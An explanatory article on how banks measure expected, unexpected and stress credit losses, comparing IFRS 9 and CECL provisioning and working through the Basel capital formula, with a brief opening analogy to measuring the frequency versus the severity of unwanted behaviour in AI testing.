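# Expected, unexpected and stress losses in bank capital rules, and what they imply for measuring AI misbehavior

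## The three losses and the decision each one serves

Bank capital rules set how much of a bank's lending its owners must fund with their own money, so that the owners lose money before depositors do when borrowers fail to repay. Regulators measure how much a bank might lose on its loans in three ways. Expected loss (EL) is the average loss that a bank forecasts over a stated period. Unexpected loss (UL) is the gap between that average and a much larger loss that the bank should exceed only with a small stated probability. Stress loss is the loss that a bank or its supervisor projects for one specified severe scenario, such as a deep recession, without assigning the scenario a probability.

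Banks use each number for a different decision, and using the wrong one causes problems. A bank with only enough resources for an average year would fail in the first really bad one. Charging every borrower enough to cover a deep recession would soon drive them all away.

People who test AI systems face a similar split. They can measure how often per task a system does something unwanted in ordinary use, or search for a situation in which it does something very bad. They cannot infer how bad the worst case is from a low rate, or how often to expect the worst case from the fact that a long search found it.

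### Where a loss lands

A bank takes deposits and lends much of the money out. The loans are its assets, and the deposits are liabilities, because the bank owes them to its customers. *Bank Capital Requirements* (Scott and Labonte, 2023), a primer for the US Congress, defines capital as the value of a bank's assets minus the value of its liabilities, which amounts to the owners' stake. Capital is a source of funding, so although people often speak of banks "holding" it, a bank with plenty of capital may have very little cash.

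Imagine a bank with $100 of loans, $90 of deposits and therefore $10 of capital. Over the year it earns $2 after paying interest and staff. If borrowers default and cost it $1, it still makes a profit of $1. If they cost it $5, the losses wipe out the $2 of earnings and take another $3 from capital, which falls to $7. The deposits are still covered, because the bank has $97 of assets against the $90 it owes depositors. The bank owes more than it owns only if credit losses pass $12.

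Accounting standards require banks to estimate credit losses before loans default and to charge the estimate against profit. The amount a bank has already charged is its provision (Americans usually say "allowance"). When a loan later goes bad, the bank writes it off against the provision, and profit falls again only if the loss exceeds the estimate. How early a bank must make provisions, and how many years of future losses they must cover, depend on the accounting standard and on how much the loan has deteriorated.

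Regulators define capital more strictly than accountants do. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards. Under these standards, the capital that absorbs losses first is called common equity tier 1 (CET1) and consists mainly of common shares and retained earnings. Retained earnings include the current year's profit or loss, so a quarterly loss can reduce CET1 directly.

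Regulators then divide capital by risk-weighted assets (RWA), the bank's assets each scaled by a regulatory measure of its risk. Without the scaling, a bank would need the same capital for a risky loan as for a safe one, and would have a reason to prefer the risky loan because it pays more. But the weights can be wrong. Scott and Labonte give the example of highly rated mortgage securities. Banks bought them before 2008 partly because the securities paid more than other assets with the same weight, and they then lost far more than expected. Regulators therefore also set a leverage ratio, which ignores risk, as a backstop.

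Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, a bank needs CET1 of at least 4.5 percent of RWA. Its total capital, which also includes weaker instruments such as some long-term debt, must be at least 8 percent of RWA. A CET1 buffer of another 2.5 percent of RWA comes on top of the minimum.

### The average year

Expected loss is the product of three estimates:

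EL = PD × LGD × EAD

The probability of default (PD) is the share of borrowers of a given quality that a bank expects to default within a set period, which is one year in the Basel rules. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the amount owed that the bank loses when a borrower defaults, after selling any collateral and recovering what it can. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount owed at the moment of default. This can be more than the borrower owes today, because a company in trouble tends to draw on whatever credit line it still has. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, banks with their supervisor's approval estimate PD themselves, and sometimes LGD and EAD too.

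As a running example, take a bank with $1 billion of corporate loans: 1,000 loans of $1 million each, all fully drawn. Over the long run, 1 percent of such companies default in a year. The bank estimates that in a downturn it would lose 45 percent of each defaulted loan. It therefore counts on ten defaults a year at $450,000 each:

0.01 × 0.45 × $1 billion = $4.5 million

The 45 percent is this bank's own estimate of LGD in a downturn, when recoveries tend to shrink because collateral loses value just as the bank has to sell it. (For banks that do not estimate LGD themselves, the chapter on risk components in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* prescribes 40 percent for unsecured senior loans to ordinary companies and 45 percent for those to financial firms.) Regulatory EL thus multiplies a default rate from normal conditions by a loss rate from a downturn, so it will generally be higher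 than a true statistical average, as the Basel Committee acknowledged in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). If the bank in the example lost only 35 percent on defaulted loans over a full cycle of good and bad years, its statistical average would be $3.5 million.

Either way, banks treat the average loss as a cost of doing business and build it into the price of their loans. In the example, an extra 0.45 percentage points of interest across the portfolio would roughly cover it.

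### The bad year and the cut-off

Actual losses vary from year to year around the average. If we could run the same portfolio through many thousands of separate years, a plot of how often each size of loss occurred would have a hump around the expected loss or slightly below it, and a long thin tail to the right. The plot is lopsided because a year with no defaults would be only $4.5 million better than the $4.5 million forecast, while a terrible year can cost many times that amount.

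At the far end of the tail the bank loses its entire loan book. The Basel Committee's note rejects the idea of holding capital against that event, because it is so unlikely and the money has better uses. Supervisors instead decide how often they are willing to see a bank fail from credit losses, and then look for the loss that goes with that frequency. The Basel rules put the cut-off at a confidence level of 99.9 percent, which means that in the model, losses exceed the cut-off once in a thousand years on average. Risk managers call the loss at the cut-off value-at-risk (VaR). UL is the distance to it from the average:

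UL = VaR at 99.9 percent − EL

If a bank has capital equal to UL and its provisions or revenues cover EL, it has a 99.9 percent chance of staying solvent through the year. If provisions and revenues don't cover EL, expected losses use up some of the capital meant for unexpected losses, and the chance of staying solvent falls below 99.9 percent.

No bank has anything like a thousand years of records, so the 99.9 percent level, or "once in a thousand years", is better read as a cut-off with a safety margin than as a prediction of how often banks will fail. The Committee says it chose such a high level partly to protect against errors in banks' own estimates and in the model, and partly because some of the capital that counts towards the total absorbs losses less well than the rest.

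The length of the tail depends heavily on whether borrowers default together. If the 1,000 companies in the example failed independently, the bank would see more than 21 defaults in fewer than one year in a thousand. With a loss of 45 percent on each defaulted loan, the cut-off would be about $9.5 million, only about twice the expected loss. But an economic downturn gets many companies into trouble at once. The asset correlation measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together with the economy, and raising it lengthens the tail without changing the average loss. The Committee's note compares two stylised portfolios with the same EL. Losses on the first, which resembles a book of large corporate loans, swing widely from year to year, while losses on the second, which resembles a book of household loans, stay close to the average. A bank holding the first portfolio therefore needs more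 capital, even though the EL is the same.

A fixed formula turns the bank's estimates into a capital requirement, K, for each dollar of exposure. Regulators then convert K into risk-weighted assets:

RWA = 12.5 × K × EAD

The 12.5 is 1 divided by 8 percent, so a bank that exactly meets the 8 percent minimum for total capital holds the amount the formula produced. A loan with a K of 4 cents per dollar counts at half its face value. K covers only UL here, and the overview chapter of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* leaves expected losses to a separate treatment.

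### A loss that depends on a story

A stress loss starts from a narrative. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk. Share prices fall about 58 percent in three quarters, companies cut jobs and investment, and US unemployment rises from 4.5 percent to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall 30 percent. The Federal Reserve bases its severe scenarios on past recessions. It first sets a path for unemployment, then sets consistent paths for other measures of economic activity. To estimate the loss, the Federal Reserve (2026) runs the scenario through its own models, using data that the banks supply about their loans and finances.

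For the 32 large banks in the 2026 test, the models projected nearly $708 billion of losses over nine quarters. In the results published in June (Federal Reserve, 2026), the banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent and recovers to 12.7 percent by the end. Capital falls by less than the total losses because the banks keep earning money through the hypothetical recession, and those earnings absorb part of the losses, as the $2 did at the tiny bank.

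The Federal Reserve says its scenarios are not forecasts, but the loss figure is a conditional forecast of about how much these banks would lose if the recession in the scenario happened. If L is the loss, the average loss is E[L] and the stress loss is E[L | scenario]. VaR is a point on the loss curve with a known share of outcomes beyond it, at least inside the model. A stress loss of the same dollar amount has no such share, because nobody has said how likely the recession is.

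The contrast is not quite as sharp as this suggests, because the Basel formula also assumes a bad economy. It computes the average loss on each loan given a very poor value of a single factor that represents the state of the economy. The modeller derives that value from the 99.9 percent confidence level, whereas the Federal Reserve writes its recession scenario directly.

Stress testers can attach probabilities to their scenarios. *Stress Testing and Other Risk Management Tools* describes how a tester can generate a scenario from the statistical distribution of economic variables, which gives it a probability. In practice, many testers have only ranked their scenarios with words such as "adverse" and "severely adverse". Berkowitz objects in *A coherent framework for stress testing* that a bank then has two sets of forecasts, one from its risk model and one from its stress tests, and no stated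 probability to connect them. One remedy is to give each scenario a probability, even a subjective one, and include the scenario in the risk model. That would be tidier, but the probability of a recession unlike any in the data is mostly guesswork, and a precise-looking number might hide that.

Because a stress scenario has no probability attached, it can change from one year to the next, and the stress loss changes with it even if the loans stay the same. Between the 2025 and 2026 tests, the Federal Reserve increased the assumed fall in commercial property prices from 30 to 39 percent and reduced the assumed fall in economic output from 7.8 to 4.6 percent. A bank that held many of the same office loans in both years would look worse in the 2026 test.

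### Matching the numbers to decisions

| Quantity | Question | Time horizon | Who computes it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | What do these loans lose on average? | One year in Basel rules; up to the life of the loan in accounting | The bank | Loan pricing and provisions |
| Unexpected loss | How much more than the average could they lose, short of a one-in-a-thousand year? | One year | The bank supplies estimates; a fixed Basel formula does the rest | Minimum capital |
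| Stress loss | What would they lose if this scenario happened? | Nine quarters in the US test | In the US test, the Federal Reserve, with data from the banks | The buffer above the minimum, and limits on dividends |

The penalties for falling short also differ. The provisions chapter of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* requires banks to compare their total EL with their provisions and deduct any shortfall from their regulatory capital. A bank that drops below its minimum capital faces intervention by its supervisor and, eventually, closure. A bank that dips into its buffer stays open but must restrict dividends, share buybacks and bonuses until it has rebuilt the buffer. In the United States, this buffer is the stress capital buffer (SCB), which depends on the fall in the CET1 ratio that the Federal Reserve projects for each bank and is at least 2.5 percent of RWA.

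The June 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer, because the Federal Reserve had voted in February to keep the buffers fixed until 2027 while it took public comments on its models. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Board voted 6–1 in September to invite comment on scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years.

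## Setting provisions for expected losses: IFRS 9 and CECL

Banks set provisions for expected losses under accounting rules, which bank supervisors do not write. The two main standards are IFRS 9, from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), and current expected credit losses (CECL), from the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Both require a bank to estimate an average loss. They differ in how many years of losses the bank counts on a healthy loan, and in the running example the provision under CECL is almost twice as large as under IFRS 9.

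### Why banks stopped waiting for trouble

Under the older "incurred loss" rules, a bank made a provision only after a trigger event, such as a missed payment or a borrower losing a job. A bank could know from long experience that about one in a hundred of its loans would default each year and still set very little aside, because the trigger events had not yet happened.

In the financial crisis of 2007–09, the triggers for provisions occurred together. *Same same but different*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Behn and Couaillier, reports that provisions quadrupled relative to loans. The losses cut into capital just when banks had most trouble replacing it, and critics complained that banks had provided "too little, too late". In 2009 the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of regulators, argued that recognizing losses earlier could have dampened the crisis's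 swings, and urged both accounting bodies to reconsider their rules. The IASB published IFRS 9 in 2014, and banks began using it in 2018. The FASB published CECL in 2016, with a start date of 2020 for listed companies.

*The new era of expected credit loss provisioning* (Cohen and Edwards, 2017) considers a reasonable argument against setting money aside for a loan that is performing well. If the interest on a loan already covers its average loss, a first-day provision books the cost before any of the income that pays for it. The paper replies that loan prices don't always reflect the risk. It adds that most banks have spare capital in good times, so the need for capital does little to discourage risky lending. A first-day provision, by contrast, makes the bank bear some of the cost of a risky loan when it decides whether to make it. Neither point determines how large the first-day provision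 should be.

### IFRS 9: three stages

Under IFRS 9, the size of the provision depends on how far the loan's credit quality has fallen since the bank made it. A new loan normally starts in stage 1, where the bank provides for the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months. If the loan's credit risk then increases significantly, the bank moves it to stage 2 and provides for expected losses over its remaining life. Stage 3 holds impaired loans, which mostly means loans in default. The bank still provides for lifetime expected losses, but once a loan has defaulted, only the size of the loss is uncertain.

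Behn and Couaillier define the "12-month expected loss" as the probability of default in the next year multiplied by the full loss if that default happens. The term is easy to misread as the money a bank expects to lose in the coming year, but it also includes later losses from a default in that year. If a borrower defaults in month 11 and the bank then spends three years selling the borrower's factory, the whole loss counts, including the part that shows up in year four.

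To decide whether a loan belongs in stage 2, the bank compares today's risk of default over the loan's remaining life with the risk it saw when it made the loan. The text of IFRS 9 on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, bases the decision on how much the risk has changed. A loan to a company that looked risky when it borrowed and looks equally risky now stays in stage 1, while a loan to a company that has slipped from very safe to middling may move to stage 2, even though that company is still the safer of the two. This makes some sense if the bank charged the risky company a high interest rate from the start and charged the safe one a low rate that no longer covers its risk.

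The test is based on the chance of default, not the expected amount of loss. Good collateral therefore doesn't keep a deteriorating borrower's loan in stage 1, although it reduces the provision in either stage.

IFRS 9 doesn't define a "significant" increase in credit risk numerically, so each bank sets its own threshold. As a backstop, the standard presumes a significant increase once payments are more than 30 days late, unless the bank has evidence to the contrary. But a bank can't wait for late payments if it could get forward-looking information without undue cost or effort. A bank may assume that a loan with low credit risk in absolute terms has not deteriorated significantly. If a borrower recovers enough, the bank returns to provisioning for 12-month losses and reports the reduction in the provision as a gain.

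At every stage, the bank must estimate what the standard calls "an unbiased and probability-weighted amount". A passage of IFRS 9 that appears in the IFRS Foundation's *Incorporation of forward-looking scenarios* rules out using the worst case, the best case or the most likely case. A borrower with a 1 percent PD will most likely repay everything, so a bank that provided for the most likely outcome on each loan would have no provisions until borrowers got into serious trouble.

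### CECL: lifetime losses from the first day

CECL has no stages. A US bank provides for lifetime losses on every loan from the day it makes the loan, so it never has to decide whether credit risk has increased "significantly". But it must forecast losses many years ahead on loans that show no sign of trouble.

"Lifetime" means the contractual term, shortened for expected early repayments. The *Interagency Policy Statement on Allowances for Credit Losses*, from the Federal Reserve and the other US banking agencies, excludes renewals and extensions unless the contract gives the borrower an option that the bank cannot unconditionally cancel. Banks group loans with similar risks and estimate losses for each group. They may multiply PD by LGD, apply a historical loss rate, or use another reasonable method.

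CECL, introduced in the FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2016-13* (2016), requires banks to base their loss estimates on past events, current conditions and "reasonable and supportable forecasts". Each bank decides how far ahead its forecasts meet that standard. Nobody can forecast unemployment ten years out with any confidence, so for later years the bank must revert to historical losses, either at once or gradually. It may adjust the historical losses if, say, its lending standards used to be looser, but not for its view of the economy in those later years.

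How a bank moves from its forecast back to its historical average can change its expected losses considerably. Suppose it holds $100 million of five-year loans in a weak economy. It forecasts losses of 1.2 percent a year for the first two years, and its historical average is 0.6 percent. If it reverts to the average immediately after that, it expects to lose 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 4.2 percent, or $4.2 million. If it reverts in equal steps, the last three years become 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 percent, and the total rises to $4.8 million. Both totals ignore repayments, and both methods comply with the standard.

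### One portfolio under both standards

The bank in the earlier example has $1 billion of corporate loans. Suppose $900 million of them are healthy, with a 12-month PD of 0.8 percent and a lifetime PD of 2.4 percent. The other $100 million have deteriorated since the bank made them but have not defaulted, and their lifetime PD is 8 percent. LGD is 35 percent, the bank's average over good and bad years. For simplicity, the example leaves out discounting, which would reduce the value of losses further in the future.

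| Loans | IFRS 9 provision | CECL provision |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million, healthy | 0.8% × 35% × $900m = $2.52m | 2.4% × 35% × $900m = $7.56m |
| $100 million, deteriorated | 8% × 35% × $100m = $2.80m | 8% × 35% × $100m = $2.80m |
| Total | $5.3m | $10.4m |

The entire gap comes from the healthy loans, because both standards count lifetime losses on the deteriorated ones. An analyst who didn't know this might compare a European bank's provisions with an American bank's and conclude that the American bank had made much worse loans.

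Suppose another $100 million of healthy loans deteriorate, and their lifetime PD also rises to 8 percent. Under IFRS 9 the provision on them jumps from $280,000 to $2.8 million, ten times as much, because the PD has risen and the horizon has lengthened from 12 months to the life of the loan. Accountants call this jump a cliff effect. Under CECL the provision rises from $840,000 to $2.8 million. The increase is smaller because the bank had already provisioned for lifetime losses on every loan, including the large majority that will never deteriorate.

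*Processing forward-looking loan loss provisions* (Dejuan-Bitria, 2026) found that CECL provisions are harder for shareholders to interpret, especially when they come from new lending. A bank that makes many good loans in one quarter reports a large expense immediately but earns the interest over several years, so healthy growth can look like bad news. This finding gives some support to the old objection about pricing.

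### Today's default rate or the long-run one

The average loss depends on which conditions the bank averages over. A long-run PD averages over good and bad years, so it hardly moves with the economy. A current-conditions PD reflects the present economy and the bank's forecast for it. Banks need a current-conditions PD for accounting provisions but can use a long-run PD for the Basel EL, so they have to adjust their regulatory estimates before using them in the accounts.

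Some numbers from Abad, Ikeda and Suarez (2025), in *From Incurred to Expected Loss*, a model of a typical euro area bank, make the difference concrete. In their model the safer companies default at a rate of 0.51 percent in an expansion year and 1.80 percent in a contraction year, for a long-run average of 0.81 percent. An expansion has a 15 percent chance of giving way to a contraction in the next year. A bank forecasting during an expansion should therefore use

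0.85 × 0.51% + 0.15 × 1.80% = 0.70%

During a contraction, the chance of another bad year is 50 percent, and the same calculation gives a PD of about 1.16 percent. The long-run PD would have stayed at 0.81 percent throughout. Provisions based on current conditions are therefore a better estimate of next year's losses, but they also rise by about two-thirds when the economy turns down. A standard-setter who wants provisions to reflect current conditions has to accept that they will rise in a downturn.

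### Why a bad scenario belongs in an average

Most banks that use IFRS 9 forecast losses under an optimistic, a base and a pessimistic scenario, and then weight the results. Suppose the base case gives a loss of 4 (in millions of dollars, say), the optimistic case 3 and the pessimistic case 12, with weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent:

0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.4

The provision is 5.4, above the base case of 4, even though the two alternatives are equally likely. A good economy saves the bank only 1, because the base-case loss is already low, while a bad one costs it an extra 8. If the pessimistic loss were 5, the average would be 4 and the bank could use the base case alone. Banks need several scenarios when losses don't move in proportion to the economy, according to an expert group whose view the IFRS Foundation (2016) presented in a webcast. Using several scenarios can also affect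 staging, since a loan might stay comfortably in stage 1 in the base case but have an average default risk high enough for stage 2.

The loss of 12 might well come from a recession as severe as the one in a stress test. The stress test result would include the full 12, whereas the provision includes only a fifth of it.

The provision is sensitive to the scenario weights, which the bank chooses by judgment. If the bank moves ten percentage points of weight from the base case to the pessimistic one, the provision rises from 5.4 to 6.2, even though no loan or forecast has changed. *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), by the audit firm Forvis Mazars, found that most of the banks it examined gave their downside scenarios a weight of 20 percent or more. Folpmers (2026), in *Counterintuitive IFRS 9 Results*, points out that in exceptional cases the "pessimistic" scenario produces lower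 losses than the "optimistic" one, so a bank needs to check the losses in each scenario before deciding that giving the pessimistic one more weight is prudent.

CECL allows banks to use several scenarios but doesn't require them to. The bank records its best estimate within a range. A US bank that relied on a single central forecast could arrive at 4 in this example, unless its loss history or a later adjustment already accounted for the bad outcomes.

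### Overlays: what the model leaves out

Banks estimate PDs from data on past borrowers, so the estimates can be wrong when conditions are new. In 2020 governments closed much of the economy and gave companies money to survive. A model that linked defaults to collapsing output would have predicted far too many defaults. When managers don't trust the model's estimate, they adjust it by hand. Europeans call this an overlay or post-model adjustment, and American banks make "qualitative factor adjustments" for much the same purpose. The Federal Reserve and other US agencies list possible grounds for these adjustments, including heavy exposure to one kind of borrower, new lending policies and inexperienced staff. They forbid adjusting for anything the model already takes into account.

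Managers can use an overlay to correct a model that everybody in the bank knows is wrong, or to reach whatever number they would like, and it is hard to tell from outside the bank which they have done. Damyanova and Lozano (2025) reported that differences in managers' judgment made European banks difficult to compare during the pandemic, and again when banks began to set provisions for the effects of the US tariffs of April 2025.

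Supervisors have worried about overlays that are too small as well as arbitrary ones. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reviewed how banks provide for new kinds of risk. According to the Banco de España, the review covered how banks calculate their adjustments and who approves them. Many banks still provided too little for such risks, and some provided nothing extra, according to a summary by Better Regulation.

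By 2025 overlays had become a fairly small part of total provisions. Forvis Mazars examined the annual reports of 26 large European banking groups and found that overlays made up 9 percent of loan provisions, down from 10 percent in 2024. This could mean that banks have built the new risks into their models or that they have stopped worrying about them, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2025) notes that the IASB finished its review of the impairment rules in July 2024 and concluded that they work as intended.

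In the United States, the complaint is more about cost. The ABA Banking Journal (2026), published by the American Bankers Association, argues that CECL isn't worth its cost for small community banks, and attributes most of the burden to qualitative adjustments, model validation and auditors' demands. The association has an interest in this argument because it represents the banks that pay these costs, but a bank with a few hundred loans does have very little data for estimating lifetime losses.

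### What banks did with IFRS 9

IFRS 9 was supposed to make banks set provisions earlier. To test whether it did, Behn and Couaillier used about 30 million quarterly observations from the euro area's register of corporate loans, covering 1,721 banks from late 2018 to the end of 2022. Some of these banks used IFRS 9, and others still used older national rules, which mostly follow the incurred-loss approach. Many companies borrowed from both kinds of bank, so Behn and Couaillier could compare provisions on loans to the same company in the same quarter. This largely rules out the possibility that provisions differed because one group of banks had worse customers.

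Provisions under IFRS 9 were higher by about half a percentage point of the loan, compared with a sample average of 4.3 percent. They also rose slightly before a default, but under both sets of rules most provisioning still came when the borrower defaulted or shortly afterwards. One quarter before default, about 35 percent of the IFRS 9 loans were still in stage 1. Moving to stage 2 raised the average provision from 1.0 to 3.8 percent of the loan, and even loans that had been in stage 2 for a while had provisions of only 8.5 percent just before they defaulted.

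Some of this is arithmetic rather than evidence of poor estimates. In the running example, the correct provision for a deteriorated $1 million loan with a lifetime PD of 8 percent is $28,000. If the borrower defaults, the correct provision rises to $350,000. More than nine-tenths of the provisioning on that loan comes at default, even though the bank made no mistake, because the $28,000 was an average over this borrower and the many similar ones who went on to repay. Loans that defaulted will therefore show a big jump in provisions even at a bank with perfect estimates. Testing whether the estimates were too low requires also counting the loans that didn't default, as the usual tests of PD do.

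The 35 percent figure is harder to dismiss, but it is well below the 79 percent of all IFRS 9 loans in the sample that were in Stage 1, so banks were clearly sorting loans with some success. Some companies also fail without much warning. Behn and Couaillier say banks seem "either unwilling or unable" to spot the deterioration early enough, and the timing data can't distinguish unwillingness from inability.

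The results on capital suggest some unwillingness. Banks with more capital above their requirements made larger provisions, again for the same company in the same quarter. An extra 5.8 percentage points of spare capital, one standard deviation in the sample, was associated with provisions about half a percentage point higher. In the quarter of default, the difference on IFRS 9 loans was about 2.8 percentage points. Banks with little spare capital were also less likely to move a loan to stage 2, although the raw gap was small. Just before default, they had 63.4 percent of these loans in stage 2, compared with 65.2 percent at the better-capitalized banks.

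Behn and Couaillier call this provisioning "as much as you can afford". A borrower's chance of default doesn't depend on how much capital its lender has, so at least one group of banks must be getting the average wrong. The comparison doesn't prove which one, and strong banks could be provisioning too much. But weak banks have the clearer motive to provision too little, since every extra dollar of provisions takes them closer to the point where supervisors step in. A shortfall would also do the most harm at these banks.

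### Does early recognition soften a downturn?

The reformers of 2009 expected earlier provisions to make lending steadier, because banks would build up provisions in good times and have fewer losses left to recognize in bad times. Cohen and Edwards cite several studies from before the reforms that support this. In one of them, Beatty and Liao followed 1,370 US banks from 1993 to 2009 and found that recessions reduced lending more at banks that were slower to recognize losses. This is good evidence that delay does harm, but these banks all used incurred-loss rules, and prompt banks may differ from slow ones in other ways. Loudis and Ranish (2019), in *CECL and the Credit Cycle*, estimated what provisions would have been if CECL had always been in force. They concluded that lending would have grown a little more slowly before the financial crisis and faster afterwards.

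Critics reply that this depends on banks seeing the downturn coming. Nelson (2018), an economist at a trade group for large US banks, told Congress that economic forecasts almost never anticipate turning points. Nelson estimated that provisions under CECL would have risen by about half a percent of bank assets in 2005 and 2006, and by another 3½ percent in 2007 and 2008, while the economy was collapsing. Capital ratios in the third quarter of 2008 would have been 1½ percentage points lower than they were, and banks would have cut lending further. The pandemic is an even clearer example, because banks could not have built up provisions in 2019 for a virus that nobody had heard of. A summary of the debate at VoxChina credits Borio and Restoy with making this point in 2020.

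Loudis and Ranish reach the opposite conclusion from Nelson about the same crisis, and they all had to guess what bankers in 2006 would have forecast. Under CECL, a banker who foresaw the housing collapse would have spread the losses over several years, while one who didn't would have recognized several years of losses all at once.

Abad and colleagues avoid guessing about history by building a model in which contractions arrive at random. Their bank makes corporate loans that last five years on average, knows the odds of a downturn but not the date, and chooses how much to lend and how much to pay its shareholders. They ran the same bank under each accounting standard:

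| Result in the model | Incurred loss | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions in expansions, as a share of loans | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Provisions in contractions, as a share of loans | 2.3% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Average lending (incurred loss = 100) | 100 | 99.1 | 86.5 |
| Fall in lending from expansions to contractions | 6.9% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Yearly rate of bank failure in contractions | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

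Both new standards make lending swing more over the cycle, CECL more so than IFRS 9. Under IFRS 9, a contraction moves many loans into stage 2, where provisions jump, and the bank is more likely to run short of capital and have to cut lending. Under CECL, the bank has a larger capital cushion and seldom runs short, but each new loan needs so much funding from shareholders that lending in a contraction isn't very profitable, so the bank chooses to lend less. Although CECL makes lending swing more, the larger cushion also makes the bank less likely to fail.

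The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The 13.5 percent fall in average lending under CECL depends on how steeply the bank's costs rise as it lends more, which Abad and colleagues had to infer from how much new lending varies in the data. The model has just one bank, so no competitor picks up the customers it turns away. It also leaves out anything banks may learn from having to make lifetime forecasts. In *The Anticipatory Real Effects of Accounting Standard Change*, a study of US banks before CECL took effect, banks with low reserves slowed their lending growth, as the model would predict, but also shifted towards riskier and more profitable loans, which the study attributes to better systems for judging borrowers.

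The effects so far have been milder than either side predicted. Between early 2020 and mid-2021, the share of euro area corporate loans in stage 2 rose from 9.2 to 13.7 percent. Behn and Couaillier calculate that this increase would have lowered the average bank's capital ratio by 0.14 percentage points, and that an increase three times as large would have lowered it by only 0.42 points. When energy prices jumped in 2022, banks using IFRS 9 raised provisions more for companies that use a lot of energy, as a forward-looking standard should make them do. But neither episode tested the standards very hard, because neither brought a wave of defaults, and during the pandemic governments guaranteed loans and supervisors encouraged banks not to overreact.

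If the swings proved to be a problem, supervisors could leave the provisions alone and vary the capital requirement. Abad and colleagues tested adding a buffer of 1 percent of risk-weighted assets that banks build up in expansions and may use as soon as a contraction starts. It narrowed the swing in lending by about 2 percentage points under every standard, but it also reduced average lending, by 5.1 percent under IFRS 9 and 9.0 percent under CECL. When they cut the permanent buffer by the same amount to offset the new one, average lending rose slightly, but more banks failed in contractions.

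## Setting minimum capital for unexpected losses: the Basel formula

In a year much worse than average, a bank's provisions run out and it has to fall back on its capital. For loans to companies, the Basel Committee wrote the formula for K, the capital requirement per dollar of exposure, as

K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × maturity adjustment

R is the asset correlation. N(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable (average zero, standard deviation one) falls below x, and G is the inverse of N. For example, N(−2.33) is about 0.01, so G(0.01) is about −2.33.

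The expression beginning with N is the default rate in a year so bad that a worse one comes only once in a thousand years. The formula then multiplies this rate by LGD, subtracts the expected loss, and raises the result for long loans.

### A threshold for default

The formula starts from a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1974. In the model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes at the end of a set period, such as a year. Merton assumed that the value of the assets changes at random over that period, following a normal distribution.

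Merton's model calculates a company's chance of default from its assets and debts. The Basel Committee uses the model in reverse, so the bank doesn't need to know what the assets are worth. The bank starts with the company's PD, and G(PD) converts it into a threshold for how badly the assets must do for the company to default. The companies in the running example have a PD of 1 percent, so their threshold is −2.33, and each defaults if its assets do at least 2.33 standard deviations worse than average.

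### One economy behind every borrower

Merton's model describes a single company, and a bank needs to know how many companies will default together. Oldrich Vasicek extended the model to a portfolio by splitting the change in each company's asset value in two:

change in asset value = √R × Y + √(1 − R) × Z

Y is the state of the economy, which is the same for every company. Z is the company's own luck, such as a fire or a lost customer, and is independent of other companies' luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The square roots keep the overall standard deviation at one, so the default threshold doesn't change. They also make the correlation between any two companies' asset values equal to R. The economy would have no effect on any company if R were 0, while at an R of 1 the companies would all survive or all default, making 1,000 small loans as risky as one loan of the same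 total size.

Suppose we know what kind of year it is, so Y has a fixed value. Only the company's own luck is then uncertain, and the company defaults if

Z < (G(PD) − √R × Y) / √(1 − R)

Applying N to the right-hand side gives the conditional PD, the default rate in that kind of year. An average year has a Y of 0. Supervisors chose a Y of −3.09, because a standard normal variable falls below −3.09 only one time in a thousand. The formula contains G(0.999), which is +3.09, because subtracting a multiple of a negative Y is the same as adding a positive term.

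### Why the rest of the portfolio drops out

Normally, the risk that a loan adds to a bank depends on the bank's other loans. Another loan to an oil company adds more risk if the bank already lends mostly to oil companies than if it lends mostly to bakeries. A rule that took this into account would require analyzing each bank's whole portfolio to set the capital for any one loan. The Committee thought this would be too complex for most banks and supervisors, and wanted the capital for a loan to depend on that loan alone.

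Michael Gordy showed in 2003 that this is possible under essentially one kind of model, with a single factor common to all borrowers and a very large number of small loans. With so many small loans, the good and bad luck of individual borrowers cancels out, so the portfolio's loss in a given state of the economy is almost exactly the sum of the average losses on each loan in that state. Because there is only one factor, the same value of Y represents the bad year for every loan. A supervisor can therefore calculate the average loss on each loan at Y = −3.09 and add up the results to get the 99.9 percent cut-off for the whole bank.

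If either condition fails, the sum is wrong. A very large loan can default through bad luck in a good year. With two factors, the worst year for the oil companies may be a fine year for the bakeries, so adding up both groups' worst years overstates the total. The Committee says it chose the single-factor model because it allows capital to be added up loan by loan, not because the model was the best description of credit risk, and it encouraged banks to use other models for their own purposes.

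### Working the example

The running example has $1 billion of loans to 1,000 companies, with a PD of 1 percent and an LGD of 45 percent. Another Basel formula, described below, gives these companies an asset correlation of 0.193. The conditional PD takes three steps:

√0.193 × 3.09 = 1.357

(−2.326 + 1.357) / √0.807 = −1.079

N(−1.079) = 14.0 percent

So about 140 of the 1,000 companies default in the bad year, compared with 10 in an average one. Luck would typically move the 140 by about 11 in either direction, or $5 million of losses, which the formula leaves out. The loss at this point is

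0.1403 × 0.45 × $1 billion = $63.1 million

Since 2004 the Committee has required capital only for the unexpected part of the loss, so the formula subtracts the expected loss of $4.5 million and leaves $58.6 million.

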